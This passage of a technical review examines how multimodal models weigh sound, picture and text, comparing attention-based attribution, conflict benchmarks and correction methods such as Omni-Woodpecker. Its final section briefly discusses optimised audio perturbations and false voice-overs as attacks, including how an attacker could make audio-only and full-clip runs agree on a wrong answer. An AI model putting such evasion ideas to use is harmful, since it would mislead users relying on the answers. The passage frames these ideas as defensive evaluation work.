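Cascone and colleagues also tested how well attention weights predict whether losing the sound or the picture would do more harm. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the predictions were right for 85–86% of words, but always answering "video" was right for 85%. The attention measures ranked video above audio for at least 97% of the words. The table shows how often each method identified the words for which losing the sound did more harm.

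| Model | Words harmed more by losing the sound | Identified by attention weights | Identified by MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 79 of 543 | 0–11% | 54% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 115 of 518 | 0–5% | 59% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 223 of 547 | Almost none | 1% |

The ranges cover three versions of the attention measure. One multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector, following Kobayashi and colleagues. This version did best on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B but still missed 89% of these words. A vector's length does not show whether its content favours "barks" or "meows".

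Token count cannot explain the preference for video in every model. Judging by its total and per-position contributions, VideoLLaMA2.1 has about twice as many audio positions as video positions, but its attention still favoured video for nearly every word.

MALT's advantage over attention does not seem to come from its exact sum. AttnLRP, in the version described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), identified 53% of the sound-dependent words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 65% in VideoLLaMA2.1, even though its scores account for only 18–33% of the median logit. Unlike MALT, it also traces credit through the attention weights to the vectors that produced them. ALTI-Logit, an earlier method from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), identified 43% and 23% in the same models, respectively. All three methods follow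 the effect on a particular word.

An attribution can preserve more of the total and still be less useful. *HiLRP* (2026) compares ways of tracing a logit in image models. Holding the attention weights fixed preserved 82% of the total, while tracing through the softmax preserved only 29% but was better at locating the relevant part of the image.

Attention weights work better for comparisons within one modality. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide a recording or video into one-second units and add up the attention each second receives from the words of the answer, over the last third of the layers. They then replace the fifth of the seconds that received the most attention with silence or black frames, and compare the drop in the original answer's probability with the drop from hiding the same number of random seconds.

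In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, hiding the seconds selected using attention had 96% of the effect of hiding those selected using leave-one-out on video questions, and 77% on audio questions. Leave-one-out takes far more computation because it hides each second in turn and reruns the model each time. The test shows that attention can locate useful moments in a soundtrack. It doesn't show whether attention can tell if the soundtrack mattered more than the picture, because the video questions came without sound and the audio questions without a picture.

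### Sound information at video positions

MALT attributes each word to the positions the model reads from, so it counts audio information that has moved into a video position as video. Jung and colleagues found audio information in video positions in every model they tested, but the amount varied widely. Restoring the video tokens raised the probability of the original answer by 35.55 points in video-SALMONN-o1, more than four times the rise in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

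This could help explain why audio appears to contribute almost nothing in video-SALMONN 2 Pro, a related model. When Cascone and colleagues silenced the soundtrack for the 8B version, audio's contribution to sound words fell by 0.24, but video's fell by 0.43. In Qwen2.5-Omni, video's contribution rose under the same test. The simplest explanation is that video positions in video-SALMONN 2 Pro carry some of the sound information, so MALT understates how much the model uses the soundtrack. But the effect on the logit was only 0.47, so the model does not seem to depend heavily on sound for these words.

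The swapped clips suggest this is a smaller problem for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. On average, video positions contributed nothing to words for the heard event, although some sound information could have reached those words through the prompt or the earlier text.

The same difficulty applies to the prompt. In Ola 7B, the prompt accounts for 26% of the logit for source words, more than video does. Some of that may be information from the clip that reached the prompt's tokens in earlier layers, as happens with the question's tokens in multiple-choice tasks. Cascone and colleagues leave tracing contributions back through more than one such step to later work.

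## Comparing attention with answers when sound, picture and text disagree

A simpler way to measure reliance is to give a model a clip whose sound and picture disagree, then ask about one of them. Chen, Chakka and colleagues did this in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They also measured attention on some of the same clips, so their study can show whether attention and answers change together.

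### One clip, two questions

Their test set is MMA-Bench, which Chen and Ghadiyaram also used in their attacks with false speech. It contains 658 YouTube clips in which one visible object makes the main sound, such as a ringing church bell. Each clip has a conflict version that uses the soundtrack of a clip from another class. For every clip, models answer a picture question about which class best describes the visual content and a sound question about which class best describes the sound. The table gives accuracy in percent.

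| Model | Picture question, own sound | Picture question, swapped sound | Sound question, own sound | Sound question, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |

Swapping the soundtrack makes sound questions harder because the picture no longer supports the right answer and now supports a wrong one. Tests with black frames help separate these two effects. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 46.6% of the sound questions correctly with the matching picture, 33.7% with black frames and 25.2% with a conflicting picture. Losing the matching picture therefore accounts for about 13 points of the drop, and adding a misleading one for about 9. The misleading picture lowers accuracy much more in Qwen3-Omni-30B, where it accounts for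 30 points and the loss of the matching picture for 13.

Replacing the soundtrack with silence raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on sound questions from 60.4% to 95.6%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 46.6% to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the picture dominates, and it does show that the models readily infer a sound from what they see. But a model that ignored the soundtrack would have scored the same with and without it. The real soundtrack must have changed Gemini's answer on at least 35% of the clips, usually to one marked wrong. Perhaps the model named another sound in the recording or chose a related class. A model can therefore score low on these questions and still rely on audio.

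False text also lowered accuracy sharply, though not in every model. When a false caption such as "Video_caption: Vehicle." came before the question, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on matched clips fell to 37.8% for picture questions and 12.0% for sound questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-30B lost less than two percentage points on picture questions.

### Attention under the two questions

Chen and colleagues analyzed attention in two models on 100 clips. Text tokens received 81.3% of all attention weight in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56.3% in VideoLLaMA2. The researchers then excluded text and rescaled the remaining weights so that attention to audio and video summed to 1.

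They compared attention under the two questions using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the pooled standard deviation of the values:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{picture question}}-\mu_{\text{sound question}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

A positive *d* for video tokens means they receive more attention when the question is about the picture. *d* measures how clearly the two sets of values differ, but not how much attention moved. If video's average share rises from 55% to 60%, *d* is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 10 points and 2.5 when it is 2 points.

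In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, attention moved towards the modality named in the question. Across the layers, *d* was positive for video tokens and negative for audio tokens. The differences were larger on conflict clips, where they peaked around layer 17 for video and layer 22 for audio. Averages for each head across all layers had the same signs but no clear pattern.

The audio and video curves peak at different layers, which suggests that the values may not be each modality's share of the rescaled attention in a clip. If they were, any gain for video would be an equal loss for audio, and the two curves would be mirror images with peaks at the same layer. The values may instead be the weights of individual tokens. In that case, the standard deviation also reflects how unevenly attention is spread within a clip, and a few attention sinks could change *d* without changing the balance between sound and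 picture.

It is harder to tell whether the answers changed as attention shifted. On matched clips, both questions have the same right answer, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 30 points higher on one than on the other, so it must have given different answers on at least 30% of those clips. On conflict clips, a model that always gave the same answer to both questions could get at most one right per clip, so its two accuracies would add up to at most 100%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's add up to 84%, which doesn't prove that it adjusted its answers to the question, though it probably did adjust some. Gemini 2.5 Pro's add up to 120%, so it must have answered both questions correctly on at least 20% of the clips.

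Comparing the two models also gives little support for a close link between attention and accuracy. In VideoLLaMA2, *d* was almost the same on matched and conflict clips, which Chen and colleagues connect with the model's poor results under conflict. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B adjusted its attention more under conflict, but swapping the soundtrack lowered both models' accuracy by similar amounts: 18 points on sound questions and 20 on picture questions for VideoLLaMA2, and 21 and 18 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

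### What the tuning changed

Chen and colleagues suggest that models don't shift their attention strongly enough. They tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 1,207 training clips, pairing each clip with its own soundtrack and with ten soundtracks from other classes. Each pairing came with one question about the picture and one about the sound, and the model learned to answer each question from the modality it named.

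| Input to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Picture question, before → after | Sound question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Matched clip | 76.7 → 94.7 | 46.6 → 88.1 |
| Conflict clip | 58.7 → 94.4 | 25.2 → 79.8 |
| Silence | 71.5 → 95.3 | 54.4 → 16.2 |
| Black frames | 45.3 → 8.5 | 33.7 → 82.5 |
| False caption | 37.8 → 91.9 | 12.0 → 28.6 |

Chen and colleagues report on their project page that the peak *d* for video tokens on conflict clips rose from 0.6 to 1.6. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random value from the picture question exceeds one from the sound question 66% of the time when *d* is 0.6 and 87% when it is 1.6.

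Attention and accuracy rose together, but much of the gain in accuracy may have little to do with conflict. On sound questions, accuracy rose by 55 points on conflict clips and by 49 points with black frames, where no picture could mislead the model. The tuning seems mainly to have taught the model to name sounds using the benchmark's classes. Before tuning, the relationship between attention and accuracy was reversed, as *d* was larger on conflict clips but accuracy was lower.

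The gains extended to classes left out of training. In a separate run, the researchers trained on 29 of the 58 classes, and accuracy on sound questions about conflict clips from the other classes rose from 24.6% to 55.1%. However, asking the tuned model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on sound questions about conflict clips from 79.8% to 55.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model describes the picture as it reasons, and that this text then influences the answer.

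Chen and colleagues also added "None of the above" as an option. When given black frames and a question about the picture, the tuned model chose it 90% of the time, up from 11%. When given silence and a question about the sound, the tuned model never chose it. They think the visible object still prompts the model to name a matching sound. But in the silence test without that option, the tuned model named the visible object's class only 16% of the time, so something else must usually determine its answer.

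### Which modality an answer follows

Accuracy shows that an answer was wrong, but not whether it came from the picture, the text or a guess. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, avoid this by giving every option a known source. Each of their 1,000 test items combines a sentence, an image and a recording about three different things. The question is neutral ("Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?"), and each of the three options matches one modality. The modality selection rate is the share of the *N* items on which the model picks the option belonging to modality *m*:

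$$\text{MSR}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i=\text{option}_i(m)\big]$$

Here ŷ is the model's choice, and the bracket equals 1 when that choice matches *m* and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives about 33% for each modality.

Eight of the ten models followed the image on more than half of the items, and Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image on 72% and the text on 7%. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, followed the text on 52%. Every model followed the audio on less than 21% of the items, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 followed it on 1%.

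When only two modalities conflicted, every model favoured the image over text or audio, and text over audio. But when image, text and audio all conflicted, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 favoured the text over the image, so their order of preference depends on which other inputs are present.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is among the eight models that mostly followed the image, although text received 81% of its attention in the MMA-Bench tests. The two sets of tests used different inputs, but the results are further evidence that a model can attend heavily to text without relying on it.

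As with captions, a low rate for audio need not mean that the model failed to recognise the sound. Testing each modality alone helps to check this, as *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) did for recordings that conflict with a written text. Gemini was 97.2% accurate with the audio alone, but followed the conflicting text in 16.6% of cases. When a transcript replaced the recording, so that both sources were written, it followed the wrong one in only 1.6%. Poor recognition therefore cannot explain most of the errors with recordings. It may still explain the low rate for the barks and engines in the three-way test, since recognising those sounds is a different skill from transcribing speech.

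### Reading the choice from each layer

Yan and colleagues also examined how early in the network the model's choice can be detected. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the vector at the last position to predict which modality the model will follow.

In the first 30% of layers, the probes were correct about 30–55% of the time, where chance is 33%. Their accuracy rose sharply in the layers 40–70% of the way through the network, reached about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and declined somewhat in the final layers. Yan and colleagues conclude that the preference forms in the middle-to-late layers.

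That may be too strong, because the probes read only the last position. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that information from a clip reaches this position late, after passing through the question's tokens. The preference could already have formed in those tokens. Probing them, or using attention knockouts, would help settle this.

The probes also predicted errors on other tests. For questions from AVHBench about whether a visible object can be heard, Yan and colleagues used the probability that the probe assigned to the misleading modalities as a warning score. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a wrong answer had a higher score than a correct one 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. On POPE, a set of questions about objects in images, this figure averaged 94% across three models.

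They describe modality preference as a cause of these errors, but their evidence only shows a correlation. They also kept only questions whose right answer was "no", so every error was a "yes". A probe that partly detected an upcoming "yes" would therefore do well even if it measured nothing about modality. Testing the probe on questions whose right answer is "yes" would check for this.

### Training on every combination of sound and picture

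Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measure how strongly each modality affects an answer by swapping both. They take two samples with the same question but different answers, such as "Is there a cello sound?", and combine the two still images with the two recordings in all four ways. For each combination, they record the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the first sample's answer minus that of the second's. Suppose the margins are:

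| | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| First image | +3 | 0 |
| Second image | +1 | −2 |

Changing the recording lowers the margin by 3 with either image, so the audio effect is 3. Changing the image lowers it by 2 with either recording, so the image effect is 2. The Shortcut Index is the image's part of the total:

$$\text{SI}=\frac{|E_{\text{image}}|}{|E_{\text{audio}}|+|E_{\text{image}}|}=\frac{2}{3+2}=0.4$$

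The image's share of influence on the answer should be 0 when a question is about sound. Ma and Lin found values of 0.42 to 0.57 in versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and in MiniCPM-o 2.6 on questions about music, so the image mattered about as much as the recording. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did not help. In ordinary samples, a model earns the same reward whether it recognises a cello from the image or from the recording.

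Their remedy is to train on all four combinations, with the recording determining the right answer to a sound question and the image the right answer to a picture question. Within each group of four, the irrelevant input appears equally often with both answers, so the model cannot use it to choose between them. Chen and colleagues' training data lack this balance. The team repeated each matched clip ten times to match the number of its conflict versions, so the visible object was still the right answer to half of the sound questions.

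Ma and Lin tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni on 510 conflict items kept out of training and model selection. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

| Extra training | Follows the sound | Follows the picture | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 |
| All four combinations | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 |
| Only one of the two swaps | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 |
| Swapped pairs labelled as mismatches | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 |
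| One input removed instead of swapped | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 |

The comparison is useful because the other methods use similar material but omit one part of the design. These methods scored lower partly because the scoring program could not read some of their answers. Even among readable answers, 67% followed the sound after training on all four combinations, compared with 51–55% after the other three methods. But a model that guessed on these yes-or-no questions would follow the sound half the time, so at 61.3% the trained model is still far from reliable.

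The training seems to work mainly by weakening the picture's influence. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the image effect fell by about 90% and the audio effect by about 20%.

### What answers leave open

Ma and Lin established this without attention data. They changed one input and held the other fixed, so the change in the answer margin directly measures the model's reliance on the changed input, however the information passed through the model.

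The same test cannot show how the training reduced the picture's influence. The model may attend less to the image, or attend to it as before but use less of the information in it. The test also cannot show whether a model that follows the picture had still recognised the sound, as the decoded audio vectors suggested it had when captioning conflict clips. Attention weights alone would not answer these questions either, but interventions inside the model could.

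The model that Chen and colleagues tuned would be a good one for testing whether the improvement in accuracy depends on the larger shift in attention. According to their project page, they trained small additions to the matrices that compute queries and values, although the paper's main text describes a wider set of matrices. Only the query additions directly change the attention weights. A researcher could switch them off, confirm that the attention shift returned to its original size, and repeat the sound questions on conflict clips. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the improvement would not depend on the larger shift. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the query and value additions were trained together and may not work well separately.

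## Using attention to find and correct wrong answers

Attention measurements could help identify answers that are likely to be wrong, even if they don't explain those answers. *Omni-Woodpecker* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, posted October 2026) uses attention as one of two signals for this purpose. It then edits the model's internal vectors and lets the model answer again, without retraining.

### Four runs of the same model

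One of their examples is a clip that shows a dog but contains no barking, with the question "Is the dog barking?" The method works in four steps:

1. It asks the model whether the question needs audio, video or both. Here it needs audio.
2. It runs the model on the full clip and on the audio alone. If the answers agree, it keeps the answer and stops. Here the full clip gives "yes" and the audio alone gives "no".
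3. It runs the model on the video alone and on the question alone, to find the source of the "yes". A source counts as misleading only if it gives the same answer as the full clip and also receives clearly more attention than the audio.
4. It edits the vectors in a new run on the full clip.

The attention figure for a source *m* is

$$a_m=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{j\in T_m}\bar\alpha^{(l)}_j$$

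where ᾱ is the attention weight from the question's last token to position *j*, averaged over heads. The sum leaves out the last of the *L* layers. This is per-token attention, and it includes attention to sinks.

To make the edit, the method takes the vector from the audio-only run and subtracts the vector from the question-only run. The result is a direction that represents the evidence in the sound. The full clip also adds a component at right angles to this direction, and the method treats most of that component as misleading. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it restores missing evidence in layers 12 to 20 and suppresses the misleading part in layers 24 to 27.

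### What attention adds to agreement

Liu and colleagues do not test the agreement check without the attention check, so the attention check's contribution is unknown. Two earlier methods allow a rough comparison. Both use contrastive decoding, which compares the output logits from a normal run with those from runs on degraded inputs and favours words that depend on the intact input. *AVCD* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2025) uses total attention to decide which modality dominates, then masks parts of the others. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not use attention and instead prompts the model to identify which modality the question needs.

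The table gives the accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. CMM is a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions about whether something is present in a clip.

| Method | CMM, all | CMM, correct answer "yes" | CMM, correct answer "no" | AVHBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 89.5 | 57.0 | 75.1 |
| AVCD (attention) | 74.8 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| MAD (asks the model) | 81.2 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
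| Omni-Woodpecker (both, plus agreement) | 86.1 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 83.7 |

On VideoLLaMA2, Omni-Woodpecker's gains were smaller, at 4.6 points on CMM and 3.9 on AVHBench.

The method that relies on attention gains least, although the methods also differ in other ways. Jung and colleagues ran a more direct test within AVCD, comparing the use of attention to choose the dominant modality with always choosing text. VideoLLaMA2 scored 81.95% on AVHBench either way. Text received about 70% of the attention in the final layer, so the attention rule probably chose text nearly every time. On questions about silent video, where attention was more evenly split, the model scored 75.2% with the attention rule and 74.2% with text always chosen.

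Comparing the runs may matter more than asking the model directly. MAD raised VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on CMM from 73.5% to 81.3%, but weighting every comparison equally was enough to raise it to 79.4%.

Omni-Woodpecker includes a test that suggests how much a model could gain without using attention. The test scores every question by the same yes-or-no rule. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 82.1% with the full clip, 84.3% with only the modality the question was about, and 84.9% with the full method. Keeping only the relevant modality therefore achieved most of the gain. On VideoLLaMA2, it achieved only a third of the gain, but the rest could come from the vector edits rather than the attention check.

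The attention check may also have little influence because its values are small. In the earlier example with 940 tokens, audio and video differed by only 0.0005 in attention per token. The method adds this difference to a confidence score, but its decision margins are much larger, at 0.05 and 0.03. Unless Liu and colleagues rescale the attention values, which they do not mention doing, attention could block an edit but would hardly affect how the method ranks sources.

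A strict veto would also miss some misleading pictures. In that example, video receives less attention per token than audio, so it could not count as misleading even though its total share is larger. This does not seem to have happened often, since accuracy on the CMM questions that test for over-reliance on the picture rose from 68.8% to 86.0%.

The method also uses attention to help select which heads to edit. On AVHBench questions about a single modality, accuracy was 75.5% with no correction and 85.2% with the full method. It was 83.2% when both the head edits and the rule that divides the correction between heads and vectors were removed. Here too, most of the gain remains without the attention-guided part.

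### False alarms and missed errors

Omni-Woodpecker found a conflict in 25.8% of about 4,600 questions and changed the answers to 16.9% of all the questions. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of these changes made a right answer wrong, but their figures allow an estimate. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points on nearly the same questions. Since the answers are yes or no, each change either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong. The method therefore corrected about 13.7% of all answers and made about 3.3% wrong, so roughly one change in five was a mistake.

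The table above shows part of this drawback, as the method made Qwen2.5-Omni-7B slightly worse at confirming things that were present, though much better at denying things that were absent. A general bias towards "no" doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy. When the researchers shifted the original model's answers towards "no" until it said "yes" as often as the corrected model, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the method.

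The method can't correct an error if the model also misinterprets the sound from audio alone, because the audio-only run then supplies no correct answer to restore. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still got about 16% of the questions wrong when given only the relevant modality. The method also has no effect when the full clip and the relevant modality produce the same wrong answer.

### Writing down the sound first

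*Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simpler correction. The model first describes what it hears or sees, then answers with both the description and the original clip available. This raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 46.5% to 51.7% on OmniBench, whose questions require both a picture and a recording, and from 39.2% to 45.7% on WorldSense. Nearly all of the OmniBench gain came from speech, where accuracy rose by 12.9 points, compared with 0.7 points for sound events such as alarms.

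Their explanation for the original errors is that models recognise the sound but fail to use it when answering. To study this, they introduce a score called Token-level Modality Alignment (TMA):

$$s_j=\max_k\,\cos(h_j,r_k)$$

Here *h* is the last-layer vector of an audio or video token, and *r* is the last-layer vector of a token in the response. If an audio token has a similarity of 0.1 with "The" and 0.6 with "barking", its score is 0.6.

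Attention and alignment were only modestly related, so a token can receive attention without resembling anything in the response. An and colleagues therefore keep attention only on tokens whose alignment is at or above the clip's median. In one clip of a cat, stricter versions of this filter removed attention from much of the background but kept it around the cat's paws, which were relevant to the prompt.

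The score measures similarity to the model's response, which may be wrong. If the model wrongly reports barking because it sees a dog, the patches showing the dog could score highly. When An and colleagues inserted unrelated text into the input, the text had higher alignment and received more attention than the audio or video. They warn that a high score can reflect a general preference for one modality. The filter is therefore safer for locating content within a picture or recording than for deciding which of the two the model relied on.

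A masking test gives some evidence that the score matters. Erasing the tokens with the highest alignment made the answers worse than erasing those with lower alignment did, while the model's descriptions of the clip changed little. But the test ranked tokens only by alignment, so ranking them by attention might have worked just as well.

In failed examples, the best-aligned tokens were often irrelevant. This happened when questions involved intentions, future events or sounds from outside the frame. For one question, the relevant object was a cup, but the highest scores fell on a bartender's sleeves.

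### More attention to audio, or more text to read

Attention to audio rose while the model was describing the sound, and so did the audio tokens' alignment. An and colleagues think this helps the model use the sound in its final answer. But a request to transcribe a recording would probably raise attention to it anyway, and the answer might improve simply because the description is now in the model's context.

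They also replaced the audio with its description, which helps distinguish between these explanations. The table gives percent accuracy on OmniBench, averaged over two sizes of each model. Gemma 4 is a family of open models from Google.

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture and audio | 45.2 | 24.3 |
| Model's description of the audio added | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| Model's description replaces the audio | 42.6 | 29.7 |
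| Model's description of the picture added | 40.2 | 23.8 |
| Correct description of the audio added | 53.1 | 40.8 |

Gemma 4 did best when it answered from its own description without the audio, so it cannot have needed more attention to the audio while answering. But Qwen2.5-Omni needed the original audio. In these tests, the model wrote the description in a separate run, whereas the larger gains reported above probably come from a version that writes the description and the answer in one run.

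Correct descriptions helped far more than the models' own, so many of the errors must begin with poor recognition of the sound. For those errors, the title's claim that the models "know more than they say" does not hold. Describing the picture lowered accuracy, which fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that text about the picture can mislead a model answering questions about sound.

### Boosting attention at the right word

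The strongest evidence for acting on attention comes from *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, July 2026), which covers images and text but not audio. The study tracked attention from each new word as a model wrote its response. In the main task, the model names the fruit in a picture and then solves an unrelated arithmetic problem given as text.

Subtracting the average attention to each part of the input keeps steady attention to a sink from obscuring the changes. Attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the problem peaked when it produced the number. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the order of the peaks.

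Blocking the image confirmed that these moments matter. LLaVA-OneVision-7B named 64.9% of the fruits correctly. When the researchers blocked the image at the fruit's name, accuracy fell to 33.4% if only the current position was stopped from reading it, and to 15.0% if indirect routes through later text were also closed. Blocking the image during the introductory words "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy. With the image blocked at the critical word, the models often named a common fruit or output a statement that there was no image. The smallest model sometimes named the fruit as "money", a noun from the arithmetic problem.

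The researchers then tried to correct errors on images whose captions gave a false spatial relation, such as saying a horse was in front of a truck when it was behind it. The model had to state both the relation in the image and the one in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the caption for both, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the image for one and the caption for the other.

At the first token of each relation, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on the relevant source by a factor β and rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. If the source's original share is α, its new share is

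$$\alpha'=\frac{\beta\alpha}{1-\alpha+\beta\alpha}$$

For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a β of 50 raises the average share of 7.6% to about 80%. This drastic change applies only at two steps of the response. The table shows how often the model stated both relations correctly, in percent.

| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Relevant source boosted at the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
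| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

The gain was largest in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where attention had been misplaced, and smallest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where attention already followed the task. Attention was a useful guide to which model would benefit most. Because the image and caption stayed the same, the experiment shows that changing attention can correct an answer.

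It does not fully isolate the effect of timing, because the constant boost applied only to the image, while the timed boost applied to both sources. A boost at randomly chosen words would be a better control. The method also doesn't detect errors. Its timing depends on the prompt, which prescribes a sentence that states the relation in the image first and the one in the text second. For free-form answers, it would need a way to predict which source each word needs, and the results for the constant boost suggest that wrong predictions could make answers worse.

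### No tests on optimised perturbations

Liu and colleagues tested their method by muting the sound or blacking out the picture, An and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks, and Gupta and colleagues used false captions. None of the three studies tested its method on optimised perturbations like those of Hussain and colleagues.

Omni-Woodpecker might still catch some attacks on the soundtrack. For a question about the picture, the video-only run excludes the added sound, so a different answer from the full-clip run could reveal the attack even without attention data. For a question about the sound, the audio-only run still contains the perturbation, and the method could restore the corrupted evidence. An attacker could also optimise the sound so that the audio-only and full-clip runs give the same wrong answer.

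Converting audio to text could make some attacks worse. An and colleagues prompt for a word-for-word transcript of speech, so a false voice-over would enter the input a second time as text. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has already been shown to be highly susceptible to false captions.

To test whether attention helps against such attacks, researchers could run Omni-Woodpecker with agreement alone, attention alone and both, on clean clips, perturbed clips and clips with ordinary noise of equal loudness. They could then count how many wrong answers each version corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong.
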